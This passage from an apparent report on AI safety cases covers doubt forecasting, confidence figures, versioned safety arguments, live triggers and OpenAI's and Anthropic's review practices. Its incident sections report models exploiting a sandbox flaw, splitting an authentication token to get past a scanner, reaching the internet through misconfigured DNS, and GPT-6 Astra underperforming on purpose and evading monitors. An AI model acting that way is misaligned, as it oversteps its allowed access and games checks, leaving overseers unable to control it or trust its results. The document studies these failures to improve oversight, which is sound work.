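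They first tried the panel on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. The panel was better calibrated on these questions than the site's human forecasters, meaning that its probabilities more closely matched how often the events happened. But a forecaster can be well calibrated without being informative. If 40% of the events happened, someone who always answered 40% would be perfectly calibrated.

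The panel then estimated the probability that each of eight doubts about the cyber-misuse template would prove justified. It gave between 62% and 73% for seven of them, and 19% for the eighth, that a model might scheme to evade fine-tuning. If these estimates are right, the chance that none of the eight doubts is justified is at most 27%, regardless of how the doubts depend on one another. Barrett and colleagues expect developers to resolve most of the doubts with further work.

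Repeating the whole process ten times changed each estimate by only a few percentage points. This shows that the method is repeatable, but the estimates could still be wrong, because 50 copies of one model can all make the same mistake. Forecasting public events is also a different task from reviewing a safety case, so the Metaculus result gives little reason to trust the eight estimates.

Barrett and colleagues also propose a score for deciding which doubts to investigate first. It adds the probability that a doubt is justified to the confidence the company would gain by refuting it, then divides the sum by the effort required. Because the score adds probability and confidence gain instead of multiplying them, a likely but trivial doubt can outrank an unlikely but serious one. If both take equal effort, a doubt with a 90% probability and a confidence gain of 0.01 scores higher than one with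 a 30% probability and a gain of 0.5. A company could avoid this by first investigating any doubt that might defeat the top claim, whatever its score.

### When a judgement is better than a figure

A confidence figure is easiest to defend when it comes from data and the company includes it in the claim. For example, about 3,000 independent tests with no failures can support the claim "We are 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.001." Confidence figures can also help a company compare two versions of an argument, since some errors will affect both in the same way. *Assessing Confidence in Assurance 2.0* recommends calculating confidence mainly for less critical systems, where a company may accept less confidence in exchange for less work.

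A qualitative judgement is more defensible than a numerical one when the figures would be guesses about events with no useful record, such as whether executives would withdraw a profitable model. Nobody can reliably distinguish 97% confidence from 99% on such a question. Yet the company's decision would depend on that distinction, because if confidence in each of 20 necessary claims fell from 99% to 97%, the guaranteed minimum confidence in the whole argument would fall from 80% to 40%.

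Verbal estimates of likelihood can mislead too. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that officials planning the Bay of Pigs invasion interpreted "fair chance" in different ways. Before the Challenger disaster, by contrast, managers relied on numerical estimates while engineers had serious concerns about seals in cold weather. Counting resolved doubts is not much better, because "nine out of ten resolved" doesn't show whether the tenth is trivial or fatal.

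A useful qualitative judgement therefore has to be specific. For I, the company's reviewers could accept the 10% claim for April's mix of requests and name untested kinds of request as the main remaining doubt. They could also commit to withdrawing the claim if the mix changes beyond a stated limit or if staff find a new kind of harmful request among those that got past I.

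## Keeping one argument valid across versions and deployments

The reviewers' judgement about the input classifier (I) applies to one version of the classifier and one mix of requests. Most other claims in the safety case have similar limits, so the company has to reconsider some of them whenever it changes a model or offers the assistant to a new group of users.

Suppose in one year the company releases three versions of its main model and retrains its two classifiers once. It also offers the assistant in three settings: a public chat product, a coding tool for employees, and a service that other businesses build into their own software. That makes 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 variants. The six safeguards have 64 possible states in each variant, so there are 1,152 states to consider.

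Settings can differ much more than these three do. Buhl and colleagues note that a developer may publish its model's weights or give access only through an interface it controls. If the example company published the weights, users could run the main model without the other five safeguards, and the company could never withdraw the model.

### One argument with marked parts

Engineers who make a family of similar products, such as cars with different optional equipment, can write a product-line safety case. This is a single argument whose parts carry marks showing which products they apply to. For the example system, the company would take four steps:

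1. It lists everything that varies, here the main model, the classifiers and the setting.
2. For each claim, it decides which of these could make the claim false.
3. It marks the claim and its evidence with the variants they cover.
4. For each variant it offers, it selects the parts with matching marks and checks that they still support the top claim.

The table applies the second step to eight claims. The last column shows how many versions of each claim the company has to support.

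| Claim | Evidence | What could change it | Versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The main model (R) refuses harmful requests and keeps to authorised actions | Tests of the model | Model, setting | 9 |
| I misses at most a stated share of harmful requests | Requests from testers and users | Classifiers, setting | 6 |
| The output classifier (O) misses at most a stated share of harmful answers | Answers that the model wrote | Model, classifiers, setting | 18 |
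| I and O seldom miss the same case | The same requests and answers | Model, classifiers, setting | 18 |
| The gate (G) passes at most a stated share of the actions it should block | Actions that the model proposed | Model, setting | 9 |
| The sandbox (S) has the right settings | Inspection | Setting | 3 |
| S has no flaw that the model can exploit | The model's failed attempts to escape | Model | 3 |
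| The network rules (N) block every address that is not on their list | Inspection | Setting | 3 |
| Total | | | 69 |

Supporting all eight claims separately for each of the 18 variants would take 144 versions, so the marks remove more than half of the work. The three claims about S and N shrink from 54 versions to 9, but the two claims that involve O still need all 36. A set of brakes works in much the same way in any car that isn't too heavy for it. O's miss rate can change whenever the model that writes the answers changes, and nobody knows of a comparable limit that would guarantee it stays the same.

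The company can also rule out some variants by releasing the second and third versions of the model only after it has retrained the classifiers, so that these versions never need to run with the old classifiers. That leaves 12 variants and 57 versions of the claims. But if an engineer restored the old classifiers during an outage, the company would be running a variant that no argument covers. The release software therefore has to block the old classifiers from running with the second or third version of the model.

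The company can also shorten the argument by applying the worst result to every variant. If O misses 4%, 6% and 9% of harmful answers in the three settings, the company can claim "at most 9%" for all of them. This is conservative, but it saves no testing, because the company needs all three measurements to know which is the worst.

Developers already write rules with conditions of this kind. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI doesn't have to make a new decision for each training run, but it must measure each model's capability correctly, because it would wrongly exempt a model that met the threshold but seemed weaker.

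### Tracing an update

Impact analysis starts with a change and follows the links in the argument to every claim that the change could affect. The company lists what it changed, finds the evidence collected with the old version, and reopens each claim that relies on this evidence. It then follows the module interfaces to any claims in other modules that rely on the reopened ones. For each affected claim, it must test again, explain why the old evidence still applies, or withdraw the claim.

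With one version of the model and the classifiers, the table gives 22 claims across the three settings. If the company retrains only the main model, it has to re-examine the 13 claims that depend on that model: three each for R, O, joint misses and G, and one for flaws in the sandbox. The other nine can stay as they are.

Most of the reopened claims concern safeguards that have not changed. O still has the same weights, but the company tested it on answers from the old model, and the new model may write differently. The gate's rules are also the same, but the share of bad actions they let through depends on which actions the model tries. If the company also monitors the main model's reasoning, the claim about that monitor reopens for the same reason.

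Skipping these tests could hide a serious mistake. Suppose retraining halves the probability that the main model complies with a harmful request, from 0.1 to 0.05. If the company kept the original fault tree's figures for the classifiers, its estimate for the harmful-answer pathway would fall from 0.00125 to 0.000625. But suppose O judges the new model's style less accurately, and its separate misses rise from 5% to 30%. The estimate is then

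0.05 × (0.01 + 0.05 × 0.3) = 0.00125.

The company would report that it had halved the risk when the risk had not changed at all.

The kind of evidence behind a claim also determines whether it still holds for a new model. If engineers have inspected the sandbox and found no flaw, a new model does not affect their finding. If the main evidence is that the old model failed to escape, a more persistent model could make the claim false even if the sandbox stays the same.

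OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes such a case. OpenAI told a new internal model to post its results only on Slack, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on were to submit results through GitHub. The model spent an hour looking for a vulnerability in its sandbox, found one and submitted its results publicly. Earlier models had given up at this point.

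In another task, a scanner blocked the model's command because it contained an authentication token, which works like a password. The model split the token into two disguised pieces and put them back together while the program ran. This defeated a check on individual actions that was similar to G in the example system.

OpenAI's existing tests had missed this behaviour. OpenAI paused access to the model, turned the failures into new tests, and added a monitor that reviews whole sequences of actions. It then checked the new safeguards by replaying a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. They caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged the remaining misses to be low in severity. But a replay cannot reveal new kinds of failure, and OpenAI acknowledges that the model did not necessarily attempt the same bad action again.

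Even the claims about N hold only if the inspection covered every route out. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that on 20 September 2026 another OpenAI research model got limited internet access during training by exploiting misconfigured DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses. Such a route could stay open even if the list of allowed addresses were correct. If the example company heard about this incident, it would have to treat its claim about N as unsettled until it had checked DNS, even though it had not updated anything itself.

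### An update that made a model harder to monitor

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, shows that one safeguard can improve while another weakens. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misaligned behaviour.

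However, monitors detect unsafe behaviour less reliably from Astra's reasoning and actions than from Sol's. Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to reveal incriminating information there. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected, and it sometimes evaded the monitors during sabotage tasks. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card as calling the decrease in monitorability "substantial".

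Most of this evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra hides reasoning in ordinary-looking text, and thinks evasion may be a risk mainly on tasks that need little reasoning. Its results suggest that Astra is less likely to misbehave than Sol but harder to catch if it does. A safety case needs both findings, because the monitor matters only when alignment has failed.

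The fall in flags could also mean that the monitor detects less, as in the earlier example of a model trained against its monitor. OpenAI's other alignment tests also favour Astra, so the improvement is probably real. But a company should retest the monitor on the new model before treating a fall in flags as evidence of improvement.

Astra's architecture might be part of the cause. Fortune (2026) reports that the model uses recurrent depth, meaning that it runs its internal calculations in loops, so part of its reasoning never appears as natural language. Several OpenAI researchers, including chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, criticised an earlier article on this in The Information for causing undue alarm, and said that OpenAI had limited its use of the technique. It is unclear whether recurrent depth caused the decline, but the possibility is a good reason to include architecture in the list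 of changes that reopen claims about monitors.

Astra's ability to underperform without detection can also weaken claims that don't depend on monitoring. A developer may cite low test scores to argue that its model is too weak to cause a certain kind of harm, but this evidence is less convincing if the model can lower its scores on purpose. OpenAI responded to the results partly by calling for ways to audit alignment that do not depend on reading the model's reasoning. It has also added monitoring to all external use of Astra that involves tools, which lets it check more sessions but does not make the reasoning in any one session easier to monitor.

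### Claims with live indicators

Impact analysis works when the company knows that something has changed. To catch changes it doesn't know about, the company can write a dynamic safety case, in which important claims have an indicator that the company keeps measuring, a trigger value, and a planned response.

The company can derive the trigger from the claim itself. After the April fix, I missed 7.5% of harmful requests, and the claim allowed up to 10%. The retrained classifier missed 25% of requests disguised as fiction but far fewer of the others. If fiction becomes more common and the other two kinds keep their relative shares, the figures are:

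| | April | Trigger | Limit of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction as a share of all harmful requests | 20% | 26% | 31% |
| Fiction as a share of blocked harmful requests | 16% | 21% | 26% |
| Share of harmful requests that I misses | 7.5% | 8.7% | 10% |

The company can measure only the middle row directly, because it doesn't see most of the requests that I misses. It sets the trigger at 21% so that it has time to act before the claim becomes false. If fiction's share of blocked requests rises by two percentage points a week, the company has about two and a half weeks to retrain the classifier, so the trigger is too high if retraining takes a month.

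Triggers based on a model's capabilities are harder to define. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* commits the company to recording why it considers a risk acceptable, along with foreseeable "conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". These conditions could serve as triggers if they were measurable. But one of the framework's risk tiers describes a model that can "reliably evade detection", and sets no numerical threshold for "reliably". Astra sometimes evaded monitors when OpenAI pushed it to, so reviewers could reasonably disagree about whether it had reached that tier. OpenAI describes most of its loss-of-control tiers as exploratory.

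A trigger can be useful without a precise number. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that Astra might have critical cybersecurity capabilities, and it tightened its safeguards without waiting for proof. According to Help Net Security, it extended its monitoring requirement to all use of Astra that involved tools. OpenAI also required its strictest security safeguards for work with Astra and kept many training and evaluation jobs paused until it could move them to more secure environments.

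The planned response also has to work. In the September incident, OpenAI's monitoring system detected that the model had reached an outside chatbot, and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. The run should then have stopped automatically but did not. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that staff were unsure whether to stop it, and someone shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. A rule that pauses a run when nobody acknowledges an alert would not have helped, because the reviewer had acknowledged this one. The rule would have to keep the run paused until someone decided it was safe to continue.

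### OpenAI's safety cases

OpenAI published its guidelines for safety cases eight days after that incident. In them, OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It is still working on a framework for full safety cases.

According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the guidelines require the written safety argument to cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. Another team member then looks for weaknesses in the argument, independently assesses the risk, and presents both in a dissent report. The training team must reply to it. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the result, and each can veto the run.

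The guidelines also include a simple form of impact analysis. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security vulnerability, OpenAI must immediately start its plan for pausing every affected training run. To do this reliably, it needs to know which runs depend on which safety cases.

Control Room, a system OpenAI announced in November 2026, could help. Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* that every research job in which a model acts as an agent must be linked to an approved safety case. Each job has an ID, which the software running the model checks before producing more output. When a monitoring system or a person decides to stop a job, Control Room blocks further output within 35 seconds. If Control Room becomes unavailable, all jobs lose permission to continue.

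OpenAI put this check in the software that runs its models because researchers write and change the code for individual jobs too often to rely on that code for an important safeguard. The example company could apply the same principle. A claim about a safeguard in a shared, stable part of the system is more likely to stay true when other parts change, so a company that changes its models often should put as many safeguards there as it can.

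In November OpenAI gave more detail on its shift from sandboxing and monitoring during training towards alignment and system-level controls in deployment. It organises its protections in four layers and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. In research, it trains frontier models inside sandboxes and virtual machines without live internet access, and has teams of its strongest models try to break out of them. Once employees start using a model, it may have access to the wider internet, Slack and internal code, as IT之家 notes.

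In the example system, such a move makes safety depend much more on alignment. Suppose the company gives its employees' coding tool free access to the internet, so that N no longer blocks anything. In the fault tree, the estimated risk rises from 0.0014 to about 0.011 per hostile session. To bring it back down without other changes, the company would have to cut the main model's failure probability eightfold, from 0.1 to about 0.012.

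Much of the evidence for this improvement would have to come from the research stage, when the model is still in a sandbox. That evidence would be misleading if the model recognised it was being tested and behaved better than usual. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI wants developers to track whether models recognise tests and to set thresholds that block further progress. OpenAI reportedly also recommends red-teaming the sandbox with versions of the model from the training run, so that the evidence about containment keeps up with the model's abilities.

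OpenAI explains only in general terms, as defence in depth, how the layers combine, and evaluates at each stage whether the combined protections are sufficient. This does not show how often the layers would fail together. To judge whether the protections are sufficient, a reviewer would also need to know which layers share weaknesses and how OpenAI measured the layers in combination.

Auditors can check more than the public can. The guidelines call for auditors to have enough access to verify the safety case, and for OpenAI to keep records of its agents' actions that nobody can alter. The public would see the findings of an investigation into a serious incident after it ends. The public can also read OpenAI's test results for released models, including the unfavourable ones for Astra, but can't reconstruct the argument for a particular training run from those results.

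### Anthropic's argument about one model

Anthropic had committed in its safety policy to writing an affirmative case for more capable models that would identify the main risks from misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them to an acceptable level. In October 2025, it released a pilot report arguing about a specific model, Claude Opus 4, and the risk that it would sabotage human efforts in ways that could contribute to a catastrophe. The report concluded that this risk was very low but not completely negligible.

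The report's two general reasons are that Anthropic was moderately confident the model had no consistent, dangerous goals, and moderately confident it could not reliably carry out complex sabotage undetected. Anthropic did not consider these reasons sufficient on their own, so it also examined the most important pathways to harm one by one. Readers can therefore see which reasons apply to every pathway and which only to some. But Anthropic combined the reasons by judgement and did not calculate how likely they were to fail together.

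Outsiders could check more of this argument than of OpenAI's process, because Anthropic published its reasoning. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report and published its own assessment, agreeing with the overall conclusion but disputing parts of the reasoning. Most readers still have to trust Anthropic's account of its internal tests and security.

Both general reasons concern the model itself, so Anthropic has to reassess them when it trains a successor. They also share a possible weakness, because a model that could hide its abilities during tests, as Astra did when OpenAI pushed it to, might also be able to hide its goals. If Anthropic found that a new model could do this, it would have to reconsider both reasons at once.
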